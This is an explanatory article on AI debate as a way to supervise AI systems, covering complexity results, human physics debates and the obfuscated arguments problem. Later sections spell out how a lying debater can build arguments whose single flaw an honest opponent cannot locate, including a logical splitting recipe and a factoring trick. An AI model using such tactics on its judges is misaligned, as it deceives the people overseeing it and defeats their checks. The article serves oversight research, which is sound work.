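# When a short refutation exists but an honest AI debater cannot find it

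## What is the difference between a short refutation existing and a debater finding it?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set this up as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, and proposed training the debaters by having a model play against itself. The debates are meant to produce feedback for training. If telling the truth is the best way to win, a system that learns to win also learns to tell the truth, including on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

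The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical question. The claim is plausible because many lies have short disproofs. One crashing input disproves the claim that a program never crashes, and one counterexample disproves a conjecture. But a disproof helps an honest debater only if the debater can find it during the debate, and finding even a disproof a few characters long can take more computing power than the debater has.

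### Debaters, judges and witnesses

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses code review as an example of how a debate should go when everything works. One debater submits a large software change, and the other, the reviewer, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first debater traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without having read the change. But the reviewer had to come up with the input to start this exchange, because the rules of the game do not supply it.

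A *witness* is a short object that proves a statement once someone has it. A *refutation* is a witness that a claim is false or that a particular argument for the claim contains a wrong step. A *bounded debater* can carry out only a feasible number of computation steps. Theorists usually take "feasible" to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

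Nobody can write human judgment down as a program, so the theory of debate treats it as a black box, called the *human-judgment oracle*, that answers one small question at a time with yes or no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the oracle as a function from strings of bits to {0, 1} and counts each query as a single computation step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 companion post, gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws. The oracle answers whether a given study has such a flaw. Debaters and judge can both query it, but a debater does so by predicting, from its training, what a person would answer. The judge's queries take up an actual person's time, so the judge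 can make only a few.

Debate rules work if they provide two guarantees. *Completeness* means that a debater defending a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim. The 2023 definition requires the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c if its defender is honest, and a false claim with probability at most s if its opponent is honest, where c is above one half and s is below it. The definition also limits the honest debater's computing time, but not the dishonest debater's.

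A debater may fail to find a short refutation that exists because its time is limited. An honest debater with unlimited time could search through every possible refutation of a false claim until it found one that worked. Under a time limit, soundness requires that the honest debater be able to compute a winning reply, which is a stronger condition than that a winning reply exists. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write that the major obstacle for debate theory is that one debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute.

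### Checking a witness and finding one

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with their length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. In coNP it is every "no" that has such a witness. "Does this program crash on some input?" is an NP question, because a crashing input proves the "yes". "Is this program free of crashes?" is a coNP question, because the same input proves the "no". (Both examples assume that each run of the program is quick.)

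Human judgment fits into these definitions if the checking procedure may consult the oracle. Formally, the answer to a question x is "yes" exactly when there is a witness w, of length polynomial in the length of x, such that M(x, w) = 1, where M is a polynomial-time procedure with access to the oracle. The definition doesn't specify where w comes from or how long anyone has to look for it. Every question in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer. Most theorists expect that the converse fails and that some witnesses are quick to check but infeasible to find. A proof that NP and coNP differ would establish this, and *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, June 2026) still lists such a proof among the central goals of its field.

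Even when a witness is certain to exist, a debater may be unable to find it. *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2017) studies TFNP, a class of search problems in which every instance has a solution and proposed solutions are easy to check, but finding one may be hard. Factoring whole numbers is a familiar example. The main results of the prover-estimator paper concern questions that lie in both NP and coNP relative to the oracle, so a checkable proof exists whichever answer is right. For their completeness guarantee, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still have to assume separately that the honest debater can answer the subquestions its argument raises.

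### One bad input in a trillion

For example, a program might take a 40-bit input and crash on exactly one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible inputs. If a dishonest debater claims that the program never crashes, the crashing input refutes the claim. That input is 40 bits long, about as much data as five characters of plain text, and the judge can check it by running the program once.

Suppose first that the honest debater can run the program but cannot see inside it. If it tries a million different inputs at random, its chance of hitting the bad one is 1,000,000 divided by 2^40, or about one in 1.1 million. Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help, because a run that misses the bad input rules out only the input it used. On average the debater needs about 550 billion runs to find the bad input.

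A computer that does a million runs per second could try every 40-bit input in about 13 days. But each extra bit of input doubles the search while adding only one bit to the refutation. With 80-bit inputs, the refutation is the size of ten characters and the judge still needs only one run to check it, but the same computer would take about 38 billion years to try every input.

Reading the code can make a crashing input easy to find, or it can barely help. If the program crashes when the input equals a fixed number written in the code, the debater can copy out the number and win. If it crashes when three times the input plus seven equals some value, the debater can solve for the input. But the program might scramble the input through many rounds of mixing and crash only when a particular value comes out. If nobody knows how to reverse the mixing, the debater can read exactly what condition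 the input must meet and still have no better option than trying inputs one after another.

The reason for calling the search infeasible also changes. For the sealed program, the one-in-a-million figure is arithmetic. For readable code, the claim of infeasibility depends on the belief that P and NP differ, since if they were equal, a debater could use the code of any fast program to find a crashing input in polynomial time. Most real software lies between the copied number and the scrambler. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that bugs are hard to identify directly by reading code, but that the code's structure often suggests where they are likely to be. A reviewer who suspects a bug in one part of the code has useful information, but nothing yet that a judge could verify with a single run.

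### Three ways for an honest debater to lose

An honest debater can lose to a false claim because no short refutation exists, because one exists that it cannot find, or because it finds one and the judge is not persuaded. The outcome looks the same in each case, but the remedies have little in common.

Reversing the bug example gives a case with no short refutation. The dishonest debater now claims that some input crashes the program, when none does. If the program is sealed, the only disproof is a record of 1.1 trillion clean runs, and no skill at searching will shorten it. In logic, some false claims have been proven to have no short refutation in a particular proof system. A person can see by counting that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes. But Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a proof system with one simple rule for combining two statements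 into a third, needs proofs of exponential size to establish this. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (Li, Li and Ren, 2024) starts from that result. Whether a short refutation exists therefore depends partly on which steps the judge will accept, since a sentence or two of counting refutes the pigeon claim, but a refutation using only resolution steps is too long for anyone to read when n is large.

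A refutation can also fail because of the judge. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater names a lemma as the first mistake, the other replies that it follows trivially from a theorem and a definition, and the judge does not know what most of the words mean. They considered it an open empirical question whether people can judge such a dispute well enough for honesty to win. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, described a related difficulty to Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Two physicists discuss a problem that a listener does not understand, and each says the other has made a mistake. The physicists know which mistake is real, but the listener does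 not know which objection to pursue. Barnes's group let the debaters choose where to look and deducted a small part of their score for choosing, which an honest debater wins back on reaching the flaw. This is a sensible fix, but it only helps an honest debater who knows where the flaw is.

In the 40-bit case, a better judge would not help, because the judge would accept the refutation at once if the debater could find it. This kind of search failure is behind the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and most of the recent theory of debate is an attempt to deal with it.

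### Knowing that a claim is false without being able to show it

A debater that cannot find a refutation may still know that the claim is false. For example, it may have seen a very large number of programs and recognise in the one under debate a coding style that nearly always leads to a crash. Its confidence may be fully justified, but it has nothing a judge could check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something, step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data, and regard debate as a tool for verifying the first. They suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, a supporting argument that a layperson could check step by step. Irving and colleagues touched on the same gap in 2018 when they suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make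 intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

The debater may also not know that the claim is false. After a million clean runs, it may reasonably believe that the program is sound. If so, it has no reason to object, and the false claim stands. The 2024 companion post models this possibility by letting a debater's own store of knowledge return "I don't know" as well as yes or no.

Barnes and Christiano's stated goal is a mechanism for learning anything that a model knows. A debate can meet that goal even if it misses a bug that neither debater knows about, but it falls short if one debater knows that the program is broken and loses because it cannot find the bad input. Better rules could conceivably let that debater win without the input. But a debater who is lying about a sound program can also say "there is a mistake somewhere, but I cannot say where", so the judge hears the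 same sentence from an honest debater and a dishonest one.

### Refuting a claim and locating the wrong step

A debater may have a valid refutation of a claim and still be unable to say what is wrong with the argument for it. Mathematics has a well-documented example. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof that a rigid kind of algebraic structure, the strict ∞-groupoid, can represent every topological space up to a loose notion of equivalence. In 1998 Carlos Simpson's *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* showed that the theorem was false, with the ordinary sphere as a counterexample, because such structures cannot capture the sphere when its features up to dimension three are included.

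*Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (Hadzihasanovic, 2020) recounts that Simpson could not point to a specific fatal mistake in the proof, which gave few details in an area notorious for intricate combinatorics. According to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), he suspected that the cause was the treatment of units, the elements that leave others unchanged when composed with them. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* reports that Voevodsky, one of the strongest mathematicians of his generation, sifted through the details for years and remained convinced that the result was right. He changed his mind only in the autumn of 2013.

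The published proof had two halves, and the counterexample did not show whether the mistake was in the first, the second, or both. Hadzihasanovic gave a new proof of a version of the first half and traced the crucial mistake to one sentence in the second, in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which asserts that a certain sequence of elementary transformations always exists. *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) notes that Simon Henry had also identified specific mistakes a year before Hadzihasanovic. More than twenty years passed between the refutation of the claim and the discovery of the wrong step in the argument.

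Finding a wrong step in a proof also doesn't show that its conclusion is false, since true claims can have bad proofs. But debate often depends on finding the wrong step. In many versions of the game, one debater lays out an argument in pieces, the other picks a piece to dispute, and the process repeats until the judge can decide the piece that remains. A debater in Simpson's position would know that at least one of the two halves was wrong but would have no good way to choose between them.

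The difficulty of finding the wrong step depends mainly on how much of the argument the debater can read. Fleming and colleagues define a problem called WrongProof. Its input is a logical formula, a true/false assignment to its variables, and a purported proof that no assignment can satisfy the formula. The task is to find either a part of the formula that the assignment violates or an error in the proof. One of the two must exist, and for any proof system, checking the formula and then each line of the proof will find it in time polynomial in the length of what is written down.

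Li, Li and Ren look at the opposite situation, in which the proof is far too long to read and the solver can only look up individual lines. If a purported resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is shorter than Haken's bound allows, the solver knows it must contain an invalid step. But no method that looks up only a small number of lines always finds such a step. A bounded debater is in much the same position when its opponent's argument, written out in full, would have more steps than the debater could inspect.

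## What did the first theory of debate assume about the debaters?

The first mathematical result about debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so neither could fail to find a wrong step. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and proved that, if both sides played perfectly, a debate could settle every question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is much larger than either. It includes the problem of finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

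The number of turns determines how much a debate can decide. A judge who answers alone can decide the questions in P. If one debater offers a witness and the judge checks it, the judge can decide the questions in NP. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can decide whether there is an x such that the check succeeds for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide the questions in PSPACE. This mathematics is older than its use in AI safety. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that polynomial time with such alternating choices is equivalent to polynomial memory, and in 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian worked out what two competing provers can establish before a referee who flips coins.

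### A game with three variables

Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is the standard example of a PSPACE problem. Each variable in the formula is either true or false, and each comes with a "there exists" (∃) or a "for all" (∀). A small one is

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The first bracket requires at least one of x and y to be true. The other two together require y and z to differ.

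The formula becomes a debate when Alice claims that it is true and Bob claims that it is false. Alice chooses the "there exists" variables, Bob chooses the "for all" variable, and they move in the order in which the variables appear. If Alice makes x false, Bob makes y false and the first bracket fails. If she makes x true, the first bracket holds, and after Bob chooses y she can give z the opposite value. So the formula is true, and Alice wins if she plays well. The judge only has to put in the three chosen values and check each bracket.

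Changing the order of the moves can change the answer. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could copy her value and win, so the reordered formula is false. Bob refutes it with a rule for replying to whatever Alice does. Each reply is short, but with many variables the full rule may be far too long to write down.

### What perfect play costs

A formula with n variables can be filled in 2^n ways. A player who tries every continuation may have to visit all of them, but it needs only a polynomial amount of memory because it remembers one line of play at a time. With 100 variables, the judge only has to put 100 values into the formula, while the player faces about 1.3 × 10^30 end positions. A computer checking a million a second would need about 40 million billion years to check them all. At that speed, even a player who had been told its own best moves would need 36 years to check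 them against every sequence of replies. Cleverer methods are much faster on many formulas, but a method that was fast on all of them would prove that P equals PSPACE.

The honest debater has to do nearly all of this work. Suppose the 100-variable formula is false and Alice claims it is true. The formula stays false whatever value she gives the first variable, so she can choose one at random. Bob always has a reply that keeps the formula false, but there may be only one, and to identify it he has to evaluate a formula with 98 variables still unassigned.

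If Bob can search only the last 20 variables, he has to guess on his first 40 turns. If each of those turns has only one safe reply, his chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in 1.1 trillion. If Alice has unlimited computing power, she wins once he makes a mistake. If she has the same limits as Bob, she may make mistakes too, and the winner then depends on whether the formula is true or false when 20 variables remain. If the formula is true at the start, the roles are reversed, and Alice has to search while Bob chooses at random.

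Irving and colleagues recognised that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute, and proposed using the same network for both to keep them equally strong. Equal strength would not remove this imbalance, because only the honest side needs the computing power.

Their example of counting primes looks more like an ordinary argument. Alice states how many primes there are up to some n-bit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test that number for primality. Alice can make up her figures as long as the halves add up to the total, but Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, and the best counting algorithm Irving and colleagues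 cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

### Cross-examination

Debates of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE if the judge reads the whole transcript. A computer could find out who wins by searching every possible transcript with backtracking, using little more memory than one transcript takes up. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work done at OpenAI in late 2019, describes how a dishonest debater, Alice, can exploit this limit. She claims to know the result of a very long computation. If the computation's state at any moment is short enough to write down, she can give the state at the halfway point, Bob can say which half contains the error, and they can repeat this until one step is left. If the state is longer than the whole transcript, she can only describe it loosely, so she can mean one thing when Bob attacks the first half and another when he attacks the second.

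Their solution was cross-examination. Bob may question copies of Alice saved at an earlier point in the debate, which have not seen what came later and cannot communicate with one another. For example, he might ask one of them for the fifth bit of the state at step one million. If the copies answer consistently, their answers define a table of all the states, and Bob can look for the error as though Alice had written the table out. If she contradicts the table when he reaches the wrong step, he shows the judge an earlier copy's conflicting answer. With cross-examination, debate can decide the problems in NEXP, a class defined like NP except that the witness may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

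Cross-examination makes Alice commit to an argument, but Bob still has to find the error in a table with exponentially many entries, which nobody has written down. He also has to predict how Alice's copies will answer, which the proof allows because both debaters are copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that most of their reasoning relied on debaters who could spot an error in an argument of exponential size, and they listed this among their concerns. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used cross-examination with bounded debaters, for computations short enough to carry out in full.)

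*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) further reduces the judge's work, measured by the number of bits the judge has to read. If a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, can answer the question, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads that location, the gate's output and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The paper applies the same method to the judge's own calculation at the end of a debate. It proves that for anything debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters in this model are still "all-powerful", and the theorem does not shorten their search for good moves.

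### Why unlimited power hides the gap

All these theorems represent the honest debater's skill only by the words "there exists". A debate works if, for every message the liar might send, there exists a reply that leads to the right verdict, and the formula has no term for the computation needed to find that reply. Irving and colleagues write the NP case as ∃x. H(q, x), where H is the judge and q the question, and describe x as "a witness found by the ML model". A debater with unlimited computation finds every witness that exists, but a bounded one may not, as with the program that has a single bad 80-bit input.

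The 2018 paper called its complexity results "analogies only" and said that richer theories should change the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. It also conceded that no practical system will play optimally, and that the hope that nearly optimal debaters would behave honestly was "far from a solid argument".

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended the approach to several other proposals for supervising AI, again assuming arbitrarily strong models. A commenter objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, but perfect play in these schemes would require doing so (assuming that P and PSPACE differ). Arguments about perfect play therefore do not establish that any machine people could train would be safe. Another commenter replied that complexity classes describe how the resources needed grow as problems get larger, while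 people and machines have fixed resources. The same commenter argued that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, much as a proof that a learning algorithm eventually converges gives some reason to trust it.

The reply is partly right, since debate rules that failed even under perfect play would not be worth pursuing. But the objection is about wrong answers as well as missing ones. If bounded debaters left the hard questions open, the judge would know which answers were missing. In the formula game, however, the judge declares a winner every time and cannot tell from the transcript whether the honest side lost because it was guessing.

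### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that a trained model would have "clever representations" of problems exponentially large in human terms, and could spell out just the parts a judge needed to see. By December 2020, after a series of debates between people, they thought this hope was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

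MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin can compute anything but may lie. He gives Arthur one written proof, and Arthur decides whether to believe it, using polynomial time and random choices. If the statement is true, some proof convinces Arthur with probability at least two thirds, and if it is false, no proof convinces him with probability above one third. MA is therefore NP with a checker who may make random choices, and many theorists expect the two classes to be the same. In debate, MA covers arguments short enough for a debater to write out in full.

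The fall from PSPACE happens because a judge can infer little when an honest debater fails to point out a flaw in a very long argument. If the opponent's argument has 10,000 steps, the debater can read them all, so its failure to point out a flaw is good evidence that the argument is sound. If the argument has 2^100 steps, the debater can read only a tiny fraction of them and will almost certainly miss a single error. A judge who accepts such arguments whenever nobody refutes them will therefore accept some false ones, but rejecting them all would mean rejecting true ones too.

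For the remaining arguments, which the debaters can go through completely, Barnes and Christiano note that a complicated debate may be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. A reader suggested that the debaters write full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's arguments. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which gives the complexity class MA rather than PSPACE.

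Some long arguments can also be trusted. Suppose a conclusion can be wrong only if at least 1% of the steps are wrong. If it is wrong, checking 500 steps at random will catch an error with a probability of about 99%, however long the argument is. Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument that is either small enough for a random search to find a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

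They assessed what debate could do under the rules known in 2020, but did not prove that no other rules could do better. Their conclusion is also an upper limit, because a bounded debater can present only proofs it has found, whereas Merlin can find any proof that exists. The limit still allows arguments far longer than a person could read unaided, provided they are small compared with the computation used in training.

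### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is meaningless when debaters have unlimited computing power, because neither task takes them any effort. The 2018 theorem shows that every lie has a winning reply. For debaters with limited computing power, the claim is about how much computation each side needs, and the formula game is a counterexample, since the liar can flip coins while the honest debater faces an exponential search. The claim is much more plausible for arguments that the opponent can read from beginning to end, because the liar then has to get an error past someone who can check every step.

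Irving and colleagues did test debate in an experiment. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, chosen in advance. The judge was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six. But a game lasted only six moves, and the programs ran 10,000 simulated games before each move, with full access to the judge. This is close to the perfect play the theory assumes, so the result is weak evidence about debaters who cannot finish their search.

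Changing the scoring does not solve the problem either. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) proposed giving a debater one point for a convincing refutation and taking away two when its own statement is convincingly refuted. Debaters could concede at any time. Under this scoring, objecting raises a debater's expected score only if the objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted. Demski thought this would tend to favour honesty if the judge could tell truth from lies fairly reliably, but that debaters could lie freely if refutations were so hard to find that opponents mostly did not try. An honest debater that could not find a refutation would do best to concede, leaving the judge with the false answer.

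## How can a liar build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate?

An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither debater can locate, even if both know that its conclusion is false. The liar builds the argument so that even the liar cannot tell where the flaw is, which means that no amount of questioning will reveal its location.

Irving and others pointed out that the best play in a debate may be too hard to compute. Years later, in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation deliberately, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

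### Physics debates before lay judges

In these debates, people stood in for the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one correct and one clearly worse, before a judge who knew little physics. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little calculation. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

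The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when very able judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, or change the subject by asking a new one. So the group introduced rules that required each debater to support an answer with two to four short claims and object to the opponent's claims. The debate then went deeper into one disputed claim at a time, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

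Poor judging was a separate problem. Workers recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned badly, so the group accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition kept out anyone who might have solved the debate problems alone. A person who did not see the debate answered questions about what the wording of a problem meant.

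The rules stopped several kinds of evasion, but a liar could exploit the group's assumption that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was sure that, without friction, the water from both pipes had to go equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued that, by Bernoulli's principle, water that flows faster has lower pressure. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther, so one pipe should squirt farther than the other. Barnes was fairly certain that this argument was wrong but could not find the wrong step.

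A judge might still prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. The group did not want to depend on that, since the judge would have to weigh two large arguments as wholes. They doubted that this would work in subjects the judge did not understand.

### What the debaters built, and what nobody measured

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree with the false answer at the top and layers of supporting claims beneath it. They saw no easy way to find the mistake without checking every claim, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. One reader noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater doubted each part equally, like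 someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

The honest arguments they wrote for comparison were also large. For one question, around 30 nodes covered less than half of the honest argument. For a question about three icebergs, they wrote more than 20 nodes and reached a leaf, a claim small enough to judge directly, in only one branch. They thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of those nodes as it stood, and would need to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

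The two sides may hardly disagree about the claims at the leaves of an honest argument. The debaters gave probabilities for their claims, and the largest disagreement Barnes and Christiano reported was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. The scoring arithmetic explains this high threshold. Under a logarithmic score, a standard way of rewarding accurate probabilities, a debater who says 99.9% can expect to beat one who says 96% only if the claim is at least 98.9% likely. A lay judge who is only "pretty sure" of a true claim would therefore favour the liar.

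These figures cover a handful of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano did not report how many debates they ran, how often judges picked the right answer under the final rules, or how often liars' attempts to obfuscate succeeded. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. She said the group had "eyeballed" the arguments and had not shown the result in a way that should necessarily convince other people.

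Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work and is a likely outcome of debate in some settings. The Bernoulli argument did emerge naturally, since Barnes got stuck on it without setting out to build an argument whose flaw couldn't be found. The 2020 work is also good evidence that skilled people can make such arguments about everyday physics. But people built the published trees deliberately, and nobody has counted how often such arguments turn up when debaters are simply trying to win. The frequency is even less certain for trained models, which Barnes thought might be better at the strategy than people.

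### A composite number with no factors

Arithmetic provides a cleaner example of the gap between knowing that a claim is false and finding the flaw in an argument for it. A composite number is a whole number with factors other than 1 and itself. A computer can show that a number is composite without finding any of those factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, is based on the same idea but is more reliable. It runs in polynomial time, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer.

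Suppose a liar claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The liar divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The intervals only need to reach the number's square root, because a composite number always has a factor no larger than that. In this case, exactly one interval contains a factor. The honest debater runs the Miller–Rabin test and knows that the liar's claim is false, but the test doesn't show which interval contains the factor. The rules still require the honest debater to name the interval where the liar is wrong. Whichever interval it names, the liar divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim again.

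Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. If the liar halves the range of possible factors each time, the debate takes about a thousand rounds to reach a single number. A debater that could reliably pick the correct half in every round would have factored RSA-2048. Guessing has about one chance in 2^1,000 of finding a factor. If the debater picks the wrong half even once, the debate ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge correctly rules that the liar was telling the truth about that number.

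Like Simpson, the honest debater can refute the claim but cannot find the false step in the argument for it, and here the final ruling depends on that step.

### Why the honest side's own proof does not settle it

The honest debater could ignore the intervals and present the primality test instead. But the judge does not know why the test works, so the debater has to argue for that too. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly. The liar then makes the same complaint about these two claims that the honest debater made about the intervals. It says that its own argument shows the number has no factors, so one of the claims must be wrong, but that it does not know which.

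A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a flaw must now accept both that the number is composite and that it is prime. This is a draw, which can be enough for a liar. Barnes told Filan that the group worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

More rounds do not help much. When the debaters divide up the proof of the lemma, they eventually reach a small step that the honest debater says is correct and the liar says has a small chance of error. When they divide up the intervals, they reach a small range that the liar is certain about and the honest debater slightly doubts. Checking a step of the lemma's proof will never reveal an error, and checking a small range will reveal one only in the very rare case where it uncovers a factor. With the rules they had, Barnes and Christiano could tell the two arguments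 apart only by checking enough steps of the honest one to establish that none was wrong.

They did not think this particular example would defeat a real debate. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so a judge could go through it, and the liar's argument looks nothing like it. The danger comes from dishonest arguments that resemble honest ones and from honest arguments too long to check.

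### A recipe for defending any false statement

The factoring trick needs a problem that is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano also described a method in formal logic that works for any false statement F, provided the liar can keep supplying propositions that both debaters think are 50% likely to be true.

The liar picks one such proposition, A, and makes two claims: A, and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is false, the flaw is A, and if A is true, the flaw is A ⇒ F, because an implication with a true first part and a false second part is false. A debater that doesn't know whether A is true has no better than an even chance of attacking the false one.

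The liar then splits each claim again. To defend any claim P, it picks a new 50% proposition Q and makes these two claims:

- Q ⇒ P
- (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P

The liar can split a claim P into two claims, Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P, which together imply P. If P is true, both are true whatever Q is. If P is false, exactly one of them is false. The false one is Q ⇒ P when Q is true, and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P when Q is false. So if the original claim is false, the whole tree contains exactly one false leaf, however many times the liar repeats the split.

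The liar needs the more complicated form. If it defended P with just Q and Q ⇒ P each time, it would often support true claims with false ones, because Q is false half the time. After many splits, about a third of the leaves would be false, and a few random checks would expose the argument.

After ten doublings there are 1,024 leaves, and one of them is false. A judge who checks 50 leaves at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one, and needs to check 512 for an even chance. After 20 doublings there are about a million leaves, and checking 50 finds the false one about once in 21,000 attempts. The liar doesn't have to write out all these leaves, because a debate follows only one path down the tree. For ten rounds, the liar needs ten propositions and writes 20 claims. Each extra round requires one more proposition and two more claims, and halves the chance that an honest debater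 who is guessing will reach the flaw.

The recipe depends on the honest debater not knowing whether the propositions are true. If it knows whether Q is true, it knows which of the two claims to attack. If it can settle six of the ten propositions along the path, it has to guess only four times, and its chance of reaching the flaw rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16. A liar therefore needs many propositions that are relevant to the argument and that an equally capable opponent cannot settle. Formal logic would allow any proposition, but in a debate about icebergs, a judge would become suspicious if the argument suddenly relied on an unrelated coin toss.

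### The same method in ordinary language

For ordinary debates, Barnes and Christiano describe a looser version. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is correct and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must be strong enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it, and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then does the same for the next claim it has to defend. After many repetitions, either the claim it is defending happens to be true, or it has collected enough false assumptions to make its false answer easy to support.

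The second outcome leaves several false claims in the argument, so this version does not guarantee exactly one false leaf. It is also less certain than in logic that the method works for every proposition. The physics trees are examples of it, but somebody has to find the right subclaims each time, and the description does not show that they always exist.

An argument can contain several errors and still be very hard to search. Barnes and colleagues described such a case earlier, in a variation on the debate about counting primes. Suppose both debaters know exactly how many numbers in a large range have some property, but can only estimate how many there are in smaller parts of it. The liar overstates the total by eight. It estimates the count for each half of the range, then adds about four to each estimate so that the halves add up to the false total. The honest debater's own estimates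 are too rough to reveal an excess of four, so it picks a half at random to dispute. The next two splits reduce the excess to about two, then about one. After that, each random choice has about an even chance of missing the remaining error. After 13 rounds, the chance that the disputed range still contains an error is roughly one in a thousand, and the range may be small enough for the judge to count and find that the liar's figure is correct.

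The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later formalized the general situation, in which exactly one of the liar's answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that the honest opponent can do "no better than random guessing" and that researchers are still studying whether changes to debate can avoid the problem.

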